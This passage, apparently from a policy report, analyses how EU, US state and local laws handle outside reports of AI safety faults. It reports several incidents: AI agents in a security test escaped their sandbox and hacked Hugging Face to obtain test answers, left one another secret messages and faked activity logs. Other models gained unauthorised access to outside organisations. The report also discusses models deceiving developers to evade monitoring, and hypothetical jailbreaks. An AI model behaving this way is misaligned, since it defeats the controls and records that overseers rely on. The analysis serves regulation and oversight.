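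It is unclear whether the panel has sent any alerts. Article 90 does not require anyone to publish them, and press accounts link the AI Office's first security requests to incidents that the companies themselves had disclosed.

Finally, a researcher can send the AI Office an informal tip. According to the recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 88*, the Office should be able to investigate on its own initiative, so it does not need a formal complaint or an alert. A tip is the easiest of these routes, but it gives the sender no procedural rights.

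### What the Commission can do with a finding

The Commission exercises its powers over general-purpose models through the AI Office. Wilson Sonsini reports that the Office prefers to hold "technical compliance dialogues" with the developer first, and turns to its formal powers if the dialogues do not resolve its concerns.

Article 91 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to request a developer's documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. The developer must supply them within the period stated in the request. The scientific panel can ask the Commission to make such a request if the panel needs the information for its own work. This could help the panel assess an outside finding, because it might obtain the developer's test results before deciding whether to send an alert.

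If that information is not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model under *Article 92* of the AI Act. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, "in particular" after a qualified alert. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the rules for access. The Commission can demand the model's source code and weights (the numerical values it learned in training), and can ask for as much access as the developer gives its own employees. It may also require the developer to switch off logging so that the company cannot watch what the evaluators try. Few outside researchers get this kind of access.

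The Commission may appoint independent experts, including members of the scientific panel, to run the evaluation. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. The researcher who reported the fault might be eligible, but has no right to take part.

Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can then ask a developer to take three kinds of measure. It can ask the developer to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU. It can ask the developer to mitigate a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses these requests.

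The provision that lets the Commission demand compliance does not mention Article 55, the article that matters most for safety findings. To make a developer mitigate a systemic risk, the Commission must normally evaluate the model first. This protects developers from orders based on a careless test, but it also adds a step in cases where delay could be dangerous. The Commission can request a model's withdrawal without evaluating it first, but it would probably struggle to defend such a drastic measure without its own evidence.

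Under the Implementing Regulation, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and a first look at the evidence suggests an infringement. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. In less urgent cases, a developer can offer to mitigate the risk, and the Commission can make the offer binding and end the matter.

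Article 101, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, allows fines of up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is the limit for any company with turnover above €500 million. Christoph calculates that the limit for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. He also gives a lower limit of 1% for developers that withhold information or access, but Article 101 applies the same 3% limit to these failures.

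The Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. An outside report can therefore be useful even if the developer never answers it, because a company that received clear, reproducible evidence and did nothing would find it hard to deny negligence. Developers get at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings, and according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* they can challenge all of its decisions before the Court of Justice of the European Union.

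### The AI Office's first four months of enforcement

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler's firm represents developers, so he has seen the process from their side. On 1 September, the Commission said it had written to more than 30 companies, without naming them. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step before any formal investigation.

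According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), the Commission asked developers of the most advanced models how they protect their models from theft, what access they give external evaluators and how they follow up on the evaluators' safety recommendations. These questions partly make up for the Code's weak duty to explain. A developer may not owe the evaluator an answer about each recommendation, but it must answer the Commission if asked. The answers are not public, however, so the evaluator may never learn what the developer said.

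The pressure had increased in July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a security test and hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told companies to get their advanced models under control. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes him as adding that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases".

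In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies over these incidents. The AI Office had sent them requests for information after deciding the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The accounts of these months describe requests and warnings, but no evaluation under Article 92, demand for mitigation or fine.

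Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. Companies had already disputed whether the rules apply before a model reaches the market, as Euronews (2026) reported in July. The Commission can reasonably argue that they do, since Article 55 expressly includes systemic risks from a model's development. The companies can reply that the duties apply to developers that place models on the market, and that an unreleased model has not been placed on the market. The dispute matters more to evaluators with early access than to most outside researchers, who can test only released models.

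### Whether these powers are enough

Christoph ranks these powers among the most far-reaching any government has claimed over the most advanced AI. Before August 2026, the Commission relied on companies' goodwill. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model while Anthropic was still under pressure to provide access to its Claude Mythos model. The Commission can now demand access and fine a company that refuses. It can also look inside the model, require fixes and take a dangerous product off the market.

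Staffing is a more serious problem. In June 2026, the AI Office had more than 140 employees, with just over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported that another 38 people would join the Office as enforcement began. Even if all of them went to the safety unit, it would have about 80 people. Christoph cites the policy organisation Pour Demain, which recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. He adds that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models. In its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the European Commission promises to increase the EU's capacity to evaluate such models before release, which implies that its current capacity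 is too small.

The AI Office's small size matters more for some findings than for others. The office could try the prompt in WEAPONS in an afternoon, although it would need a weapons expert to judge whether the answers were accurate and useful. Checking a claim that a model deceives its evaluators could take a specialist team months. A small office can therefore handle a few urgent, reproducible reports well and still fall far behind on the rest.

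The other doubt is about the discretion that the word "may" in Article 90 gives the Commission. There is a good reason for it, since an office with a few dozen specialists could not investigate everything without giving up control of its priorities. But lawmakers could have let the Commission choose its cases and still required it to explain a refusal. The Act already does this when a national authority asks the AI Office to look into an AI system that the Office supervises. Giving 60 experts chosen by the Commission itself the same right to an answer would have been a small added burden.

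The Commission's powers look sufficient, but the system for triggering them is weaker because neither a researcher nor the scientific panel can make the Commission use them. Even when it does, its record under the Digital Services Act suggests that formal decisions will be slow. The Commission first fined X under that law two years after opening proceedings.

### WEAPONS from the first report to a possible recall

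Suppose the questions in WEAPONS concern chemical weapons, and a company that has signed the Code released the model in the EU in 2026. A researcher emails the company the prompt and a redacted sample of the answers. The company does not have to reply. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI a similar report and received an automated response. That response would not in itself have broken the Code, provided that SpaceXAI assessed the report.

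Whether the company must redo its risk assessment depends on the justification in its Model Report. If the company argued that the chemical weapons risk is acceptable because the model reliably refuses such questions, a reusable prompt that defeats the refusals materially undermines that argument, and the company has to assess the risk again. If it argued that the model knows too little chemistry to help an attacker, the prompt matters much less, unless the answers show that the model knows more than the company thought. The researcher cannot tell which argument the company made without at least a public summary of the report.

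If the company finds that the risk is no longer acceptable, it must act before it continues offering the model. It could filter questions and answers, train the model to refuse the new prompt or limit access to approved users. Under the Code, safeguards should also be "sufficiently robust" against jailbreaking, so blocking only the exact wording of one prompt would be a poor fix if a small variation still worked.

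If the company instead does nothing, the researcher can send the evidence to the AI Office and the scientific panel. Accurate instructions for a chemical weapon, available to anyone in the EU with an account, would probably count as a concrete identifiable risk at Union level. The panel may send an alert, and the Commission may then ask the company when it received the report and what it did about it. The AI Office can test the prompt on the public model and on the version without safeguards to see how much the safeguards prevent. If the results raise a serious concern, the Commission can request mitigation and fine the company if it refuses. It can also order interim measures before completing an evaluation in an urgent case, and ask for a recall in an extreme one.

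The Commission has no deadline for beginning any of these steps. The researcher is also not a party to the case and has no right to comment if the Commission decides to close it. But if a complaint from a company that builds on the model led the Commission to open proceedings, the Commission must hear that company's views before closing them without a decision against the developer.

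## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three state laws are the closest American counterparts to the EU's rules for general-purpose models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and most of Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) take effect on 1 January 2027.

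All three laws require developers of very large models to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report certain incidents to the state. None of them requires a developer to answer an outsider who reports a fault. But a large developer must follow its own published plan, so if the plan promises to act on outside reports, that promise is legally binding.

### Which developers and models the laws cover

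The laws share two thresholds. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold above which the EU presumes a model has high-impact capabilities. A "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained or started to train such a model and whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but only large ones must publish a safety framework, a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also fine only large developers for hiding an incident, so a smaller company that failed to report one would break the law without risking these fines.

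The compute threshold misses some of the most capable models. Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) says that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. It attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms.

Anthropic would still be a large frontier developer if it had trained even one model above the threshold. But the required framework only has to cover its frontier models, and the duty to report incidents is limited to those models too. These laws would not oblige Anthropic to act on a dangerous jailbreak that a researcher found in a smaller Claude model, however capable the model was. California and Illinois encourage developers to report incidents involving smaller models but don't require it.

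The threshold is also hard for an outsider to apply. Under the New York and Illinois texts, the total includes computation used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning or other material modification. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 3 × 10^25 to improve it. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the improved version is a frontier model even though neither stage exceeded the threshold by itself. Researchers usually have to rely on public estimates of these figures, and Anthropic says the estimates for its models have typically been too high. A researcher could therefore wrongly assume that the law covers a model.

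### What counts as a critical safety incident

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that all three laws define a "critical safety incident" identically. The term covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
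- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a chemical weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

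Only the deception category can apply before anyone has suffered harm, and it seldom covers an outsider's work because it excludes behaviour that an evaluation was designed to elicit. If a researcher builds a test to see whether a model will disable its monitoring, for example, a positive result does not count. This exclusion is sensible, because developers would have a reason to run fewer deception tests if every positive result had to be reported to the state.

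The model must also deceive its developer, so lying to a researcher or an ordinary user is not enough. Outsiders rarely see a developer's internal controls, so they would mostly come across this kind of deception if the developer had given them access.

### Why the Hugging Face hack did not qualify

The definition was first seriously tested in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. According to Arnold and Llerena, OpenAI had been measuring how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work and confined the agents to an environment without internet access. The agents used a previously unknown software flaw to escape, then broke into Hugging Face's systems to find the answers to the test.

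The hack did not injure anyone, so only the deception category could apply. Arnold and Llerena doubted that the hack met all of that category's conditions. The agents might have deceived OpenAI, or they might only have used every available means to complete the task. The exclusion for evaluations probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill, not deception. The hardest condition to meet was a material increase in catastrophic risk, because the damage fell far short of mass injury or a billion-dollar loss.

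California's officials were firmer, and on 10 August Jonathan Snow of the state's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported in September. Later in August, METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI had allowed to investigate, published evidence that strengthens the case that the agents acted deceptively. The agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack.

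These findings do not show whether catastrophic risk had materially increased. But a developer has to make that judgement before the state has seen any of the evidence, so the developer can easily conclude that there is nothing to report. If a real break-in at another company falls below the reporting threshold, then so does a researcher's demonstration that an agent could break in.

OpenAI also set limits on the investigation. The investigators could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May. They agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded, which are the questions a duty to respond would make a company answer.

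### Deadlines and reports from the public

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
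| First annual summary of incidents due | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

In California, the 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours can start as soon as the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. This wording could help someone reporting a real incident, because clear evidence from a victim may start the 72 hours before the developer has finished its own investigation.

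The report can be very short. It must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The developer does not have to say what caused the incident or what it will do to prevent another.

Each state must set up a mechanism that developers and members of the public can use to report critical safety incidents. But under California's text, reproduced by Counsel Stack, the Office of Emergency Services "shall review" reports from developers and "may review" reports from everyone else. New York and Illinois use the same two verbs, so an official in any of the three states could leave a researcher's report unread without breaking the law.

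Legislators could have spared small agencies a flood of trivial complaints, if that was their aim, by requiring a quick check of every report and a full review of only the serious ones. A researcher who has only a test result faces a further problem, because the report must explain why the event is a critical safety incident, and a test result usually isn't one.

Researchers also cannot check what a developer told the state. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, and California and Illinois have similar exemptions. The annual summaries will contain only anonymised and aggregated information.

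### How a company's own framework can bind it

Under SB 53, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The New York and Illinois laws use the same words, although the Illinois duty starts only in 2028. The framework describes how the developer decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, reduces that risk, uses third parties to assess its work, and responds to critical safety incidents, though the developer largely chooses what to write on each of these.

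The laws do not require developers' catastrophic-risk frameworks to cover reports from outsiders. But a large developer that breaks any promise in its framework faces a civil penalty. For example, if it promises to investigate every credible report of a safeguard failure within 14 days and then leaves one unopened for two months, the attorney general can sue. If it writes only that it values input from the research community, it has promised nothing specific enough to enforce.

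Two frameworks written before SB 53 took effect show how much the wording can vary. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 required the company, for its more dangerous models, to show that it would find and fix jailbreaks quickly enough to stop them from meaningfully helping someone cause a catastrophe. The requirement applied regardless of who found the jailbreak. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 listed jailbreaks identified through monitoring and reports among the evidence it might use to judge its safeguards. Outside reports could therefore inform that judgment, but OpenAI did not commit to act on any of them.

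A company's duty to a researcher depends on the framework in force when the report arrives, so neither document is a reliable guide to what the companies owe a researcher now. Anthropic has since replaced its policy, and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face hack.

A developer can also remove a promise from its framework. It has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification, but nobody has to approve either. Ai2 similarly responded to a finding about bad legal advice at DEF CON by changing the model card. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, has warned that many of them are quietly walking back their safety commitments, KQED reports. The publication rule makes this harder to do quietly.

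The laws' ban on false statements creates another indirect duty. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A statement made in good faith is allowed if it was reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a company says that its model reliably refuses questions about chemical weapons, and a researcher then sends the company a prompt that defeats the refusals every time. The statement may have been reasonable before the report, but if the company confirms that the prompt works and repeats the statement anyway, it will struggle to claim good faith. It could comply by fixing the model or dropping the claim.

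### What happened when outsiders checked OpenAI's framework

Outsiders have already used a published framework to check a developer's conduct. According to Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026), critics alleged in February that OpenAI had released a model without following its own framework. OpenAI appeared to respond that the criteria were ambiguous. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode, read this as a refusal to admit that the company had not followed its plan or updated it first. No court has decided who was right, but the dispute shows the main weakness of self-written rules, which is that a company can later benefit from its own unclear drafting.

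The Hugging Face hack raised a similar question about whether the models involved had reached "critical", the level in OpenAI's framework for the most dangerous capabilities. Several outside experts argued that they had. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the framework supported this, because the agents had worked alone over a weekend and combined several previously unknown software flaws. When Fortune (2026) asked OpenAI in July whether the models had met the "critical" standard, the company did not answer directly.

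In August, OpenAI said that its upcoming model Astra had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls. This is some evidence that a framework can change what a company does. But the finding came from OpenAI's own assessment, and outsiders cannot tell whether the law, the earlier criticism or the company's caution led to the pause.

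### The Illinois audit

From 2028, every large developer covered by the Illinois law must hire an independent auditor each year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a significant step beyond the California and New York laws. The bill passed 52–5 in the state Senate and 110–0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*).

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's section on frameworks and transparency, which includes the developer's duty to follow its own framework. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published, but may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises without taking copies. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the audit's result.

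The audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviation and the reason for it, and assess the company's internal controls. It can also recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state emergency agency and the attorney general.

The law doesn't require the developer to adopt the recommendations or explain why it won't, whereas the EU's audit rule requires large platforms to do one or the other. The report must explain past deviations, but that explanation is not a response to the recommendations.

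Still, an audit can make a developer's promises easier to enforce. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to investigate outside reports within 14 days, and the auditor finds that half of them took two months. The auditor recommends hiring more staff. The developer can publish the audit report, ignore the recommendation and still comply with the audit rule. But it has broken its own framework by missing the deadlines, and the attorney general now has a record of the missed deadlines. The next year's auditor would also see whether the delays had continued.

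The audit is much less useful if the framework never mentions outside reports. The auditor checks compliance with the framework and the law, and has no general duty to test the model or judge whether the framework is strict enough. A researcher could send the auditor evidence that a safeguard fails, but the auditor would have to connect the failure to a requirement in the law or the framework. The law also doesn't require the developer to name its auditor in advance, so a researcher may not learn whom to contact until the first report is published.

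Illinois requires large developers to let employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents report serious dangers anonymously. The developer must then send monthly updates to an employee who makes a report, covering its investigation and what it has done in response. Outside researchers have no similar right, so a university researcher who found the prompt in WEAPONS could not expect the monthly updates that such an employee would receive if the danger was serious enough.

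### Penalties and enforcement so far

Only the attorney general can bring a case under California's SB 53, and can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to McGuireWoods (2025). New York and Illinois set the same limit for a first violation but allow up to $3 million for each later one. Both states expressly rule out private lawsuits under their Acts. Anyone harmed by a model keeps any rights they have under other laws.

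California's maximum penalty of $1 million seems too small by itself to give the largest developers much reason to delay a profitable release, although Data Privacy + Security Insider (2025) calls the limit high and likely to encourage companies to comply. Even for a company with annual revenue of $500 million, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue, while EU fines for general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. A developer that broke many promises could face several penalties at once, and it might fear the publicity more than the fine.

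An attorney general who wins a case about an ignored jailbreak can make the developer pay a penalty, but the penalty provisions don't let the attorney general or the state agency demand a new safeguard or withdraw the model. The developer might fix the fault to avoid another violation, or it might rewrite its framework.

California has taken little public action to enforce SB 53 in the law's first year. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the OpenAI hack, but published accounts of the law mention no fines under it. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying. Outsiders can't easily check, because most of the evidence is in confidential reports or inside the companies. The incident summary due from January 2027 may at least show how many reports the state has reviewed.

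### New York's new office and its power to make rules

New York will create the Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the RAISE Act. Large developers will pay for the office in proportionate shares. They must also file a statement that names their owners and their contacts for government inquiries. The office will publish a list of these developers without the contact details, so researchers cannot use it to find out whom to contact.

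The office has broad power to make rules, unlike its counterparts in the other two states. Section 1429 allows it to adopt regulations that implement the Act and to consider further reporting or publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency. The section's examples include requirements to provide information after a critical safety incident and to send frameworks to the office.

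The office could use this power to help people who report faults. It might require each large developer to publish how many outside reports about catastrophic risk it received, how many it investigated and how long the investigations took. A company that ignored most of its reports would then have to disclose that publicly. A rule requiring developers to fix the faults would be harder to justify, because the section covers reporting and publication but not repairs. The office would also need to show that any rule served the purpose of the Act, so a rule probably could not cover faults unrelated to catastrophic risk.

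### Supporters' case for starting with transparency

Supporters of these laws argue that governments know too little about advanced AI to write detailed safety rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts whom Governor Gavin Newsom convened, recommended an approach its supporters call "trust but verify". Under this approach, companies design their own safeguards because they have most of the technical knowledge, but they must disclose what they do, and the state can check their claims.

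*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that lawmakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to reduce this problem by producing evidence that later laws can use. The report does not treat the law as sufficient, and says California still needs better ways to evaluate models and must ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. Some contributors to the report have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or California's Office of Emergency Services.

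Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three laws are so similar that they have effectively created a national standard. A company can use much the same framework in all three states, and a promise in it could then be enforceable in each. Congress could still override state law. All three laws also let a developer meet the incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule that the state has accepted as equivalent.

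The case for transparency is reasonable when the evidence is hidden inside companies. It is weaker for outside findings, because the researcher already has the evidence and needs someone to act on it. Lawmakers would not need to know which safeguards work best to ask a developer to reproduce a reported jailbreak and explain its decision. The developer's explanation would also provide the kind of information that supporters of transparency want.

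### What critics say the laws leave out

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a law should require adequate safeguards and stop companies from releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. SB 53 instead holds companies to standards they write themselves. The organisation also worries that the law will become outdated. A state department reviews the law's definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them. The number of capable models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations suggests that this worry was justified.

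Others say industry pressure removed important parts of SB 53. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that lobbying weakened the bill before it passed. In July 2025, it still required annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the final law did not include this requirement. Illinois adopted a similar one a year later with almost no opposition, so it was politically possible.

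Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face hack. SB 1047 would have required audits and the ability to shut a model down, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024, after members of Congress had called the risks it addressed hypothetical. Wiener has an interest in defending his bill, and nobody can know whether audits would have caught the problem. But events have made it much harder to argue that the risks were hypothetical.

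The criticism most relevant to outside findings comes from Arnold and Llerena, who argue that a law should not require proof of deception or increased catastrophic risk before a company files a report, because the report is supposed to provide the information needed to judge those things. They would have developers report unexpected events that show dangerous capabilities or failed safeguards, even if no one has been harmed. They also want agencies to have the power to investigate and ask for details. Under such a rule, a developer that confirmed the prompt in WEAPONS might have to tell the state.

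OpenAI has asked California to toughen SB 53, and Newsom has also moved toward stricter rules. In September 2026, he ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans that revive parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Under the resulting recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set minimum safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development and expand incident reporting. It could also order a company to shut down a model in an emergency, which would be a duty to correct.

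These proposals are not yet law. But Newsom has signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence. The November recommendations would make independent oversight mandatory, which implies that neither law does.

### WEAPONS and VOTING under the three laws

Suppose the model in WEAPONS is above the compute threshold, belongs to a large developer and gives detailed answers about making a chemical weapon. The researcher sends the developer the prompt. Nobody has used the answers to hurt anyone, so there has been no catastrophe. The model has not deceived its developer either, because the researcher tricked the model. The finding is therefore not a critical safety incident in any of the three states, so the developer does not have to report it.

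The finding may still concern a catastrophic risk, which the framework has to address. Such risks include expert-level help with chemical weapons, but the laws exclude information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. The researcher would therefore need to show that the model's answers go beyond what a textbook or ordinary web search provides. This may require a weapons expert, and the researcher may have no safe way to share the answers with one.

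If the answers are that serious, the outcome depends on the company's framework. Suppose the company has promised there not to offer a model with this capability unless its safeguards withstand known jailbreaks. It then has to fix the safeguard, restrict the model or break its promise. In California, the attorney general can already seek a penalty of up to $1 million if the company does nothing. New York will have the same power from January 2027. In Illinois, the framework becomes binding in January 2028, and the first audits should then examine whether the company kept its promise.

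If the framework says only that the company reviews its safeguards from time to time, the company could put the report aside until the next review. The researcher could write to all three states, but none of them would have to read the report.

None of the three laws covers wrong voting instructions from a chatbot. Such instructions can damage an election, but they do not threaten mass injury or a billion dollars in property damage in any of the ways the laws list. They are not a critical safety incident, and a developer's framework need not mention them. Even a voluntary promise about election answers might not be enforceable, because the laws define a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks.

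The developer does have to publish a transparency report when it releases the model, and the report must list the languages the model supports. The developer can list Spanish without disclosing that the model gives false voting instructions six times as often in Spanish as in English. The report must also give people a way to contact the developer. The researcher can send the results that way, but the developer does not have to answer.

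## Bias reports and bias audits in Colorado and New York City

The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois deal with catastrophic risks, so they don't help a researcher with a finding like HIRING. Two other American laws cover discrimination, which is a common subject of public red-teaming. Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have made developers report discriminatory systems to the state, but legislators replaced it before it took effect. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish a yearly bias audit of certain hiring tools, but lets them keep using a tool that does badly in the audit.

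### Colorado's 90-day notice

Colorado's 2024 Act, SB 24-205, covered "high-risk" AI systems, which play a substantial part in important decisions about people. The General Assembly's official summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), says that developers had to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. HR Dive explains that the term meant unlawful differences in treatment or impact based on characteristics such as age, disability or race.

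The developer also had to disclose these risks to the attorney general and known deployers within 90 days of discovering, for example through testing, that its system had caused discrimination or was reasonably likely to have done so. A credible report of discrimination from a deployer triggered the same deadline. If one employer found and credibly reported that a hiring tool was biased, the vendor would have had to warn its other customers.

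The notice requirement only obliged a developer to report a problem. The Act's separate duty of reasonable care could have required a repair, but a developer that gave notice and met the Act's other listed requirements would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care. The attorney general, who alone could enforce the Act, would have had to rebut that presumption.

### Why a researcher's report did not count

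The official summary does not explain why only a deployer's report could start the developer's 90-day deadline, but the rest of the Act suggests a reason. Deployers know whom a system has rejected, and they had to review each high-risk system every year for discrimination. According to Workforce Bulletin's *Colorado’s Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI*, they also had to tell the attorney general within 90 days if they discovered any. A university team's test cannot show that the tool has kept anyone from getting a job. Limiting the trigger to deployers also meant that developers did not face a legal deadline every time a stranger complained.

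This is a poor reason to exclude outsiders altogether, because the word "credible" would already have filtered out weak complaints. Deployers also have a strong reason not to report bias, since an employer that reports a biased hiring tool admits that its own hiring may have been unlawful. Some might never have looked for bias, because the Act excused employers with fewer than 50 full-time staff from assessing a system's impact if they had not used their own data to train it.

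If the Act had taken effect and a team had emailed the results of HIRING to the vendor on 1 March, the email would not have started the 90-day deadline for notice. If the vendor had repeated the test and confirmed the gap on 1 April, it would arguably have discovered likely discrimination and owed the notice by 30 June. If it had refused to check, it might have owed no notice, although ignoring good evidence would have been hard to reconcile with reasonable care. The team's best option would have been to persuade one of the vendor's customers to look for the same pattern in its own records and report it.

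### What replaced the notice

No developer ever had to give this notice. The Act was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators postponed it to 30 June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape*. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which starts on 1 January 2027, so neither law is in force in December 2026. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to worries about overregulation and notes that the new law drops the requirement for impact assessments. The new law also removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026).

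The new law covers automated technology that materially influences decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026) reports that developers must tell deployers about a tool's intended uses, known limitations, categories of training data and proper use. None of these accounts mentions a replacement for the 90-day notice. A vendor that confirmed HIRING would probably have to describe the disparity to its customers as a known limitation, but that is a weaker safeguard than warning the attorney general.

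The change helps rejected applicants more than it helps researchers. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the deployer must explain the decision and the tool's part in it, and tell the applicant how to request a meaningful human review. The review might reverse one applicant's rejection without changing how the tool ranks everyone else.

Only the attorney general can enforce the new law. Until 2030, companies have 60 days to correct a violation before they face action, unless it was deliberate or repeated. A vendor that learned of a serious limitation from an outside report and still left it out of its documentation would struggle to call the omission an accident, and so could lose the 60 days.

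Early enforcement will probably be light. Colorado's rules were still in draft in late October, and the attorney general's office had said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, objected that this promise does not bind the office and asked for at least 12 months to comply after the final rules appear (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*).

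### What New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023. An employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates in the city unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

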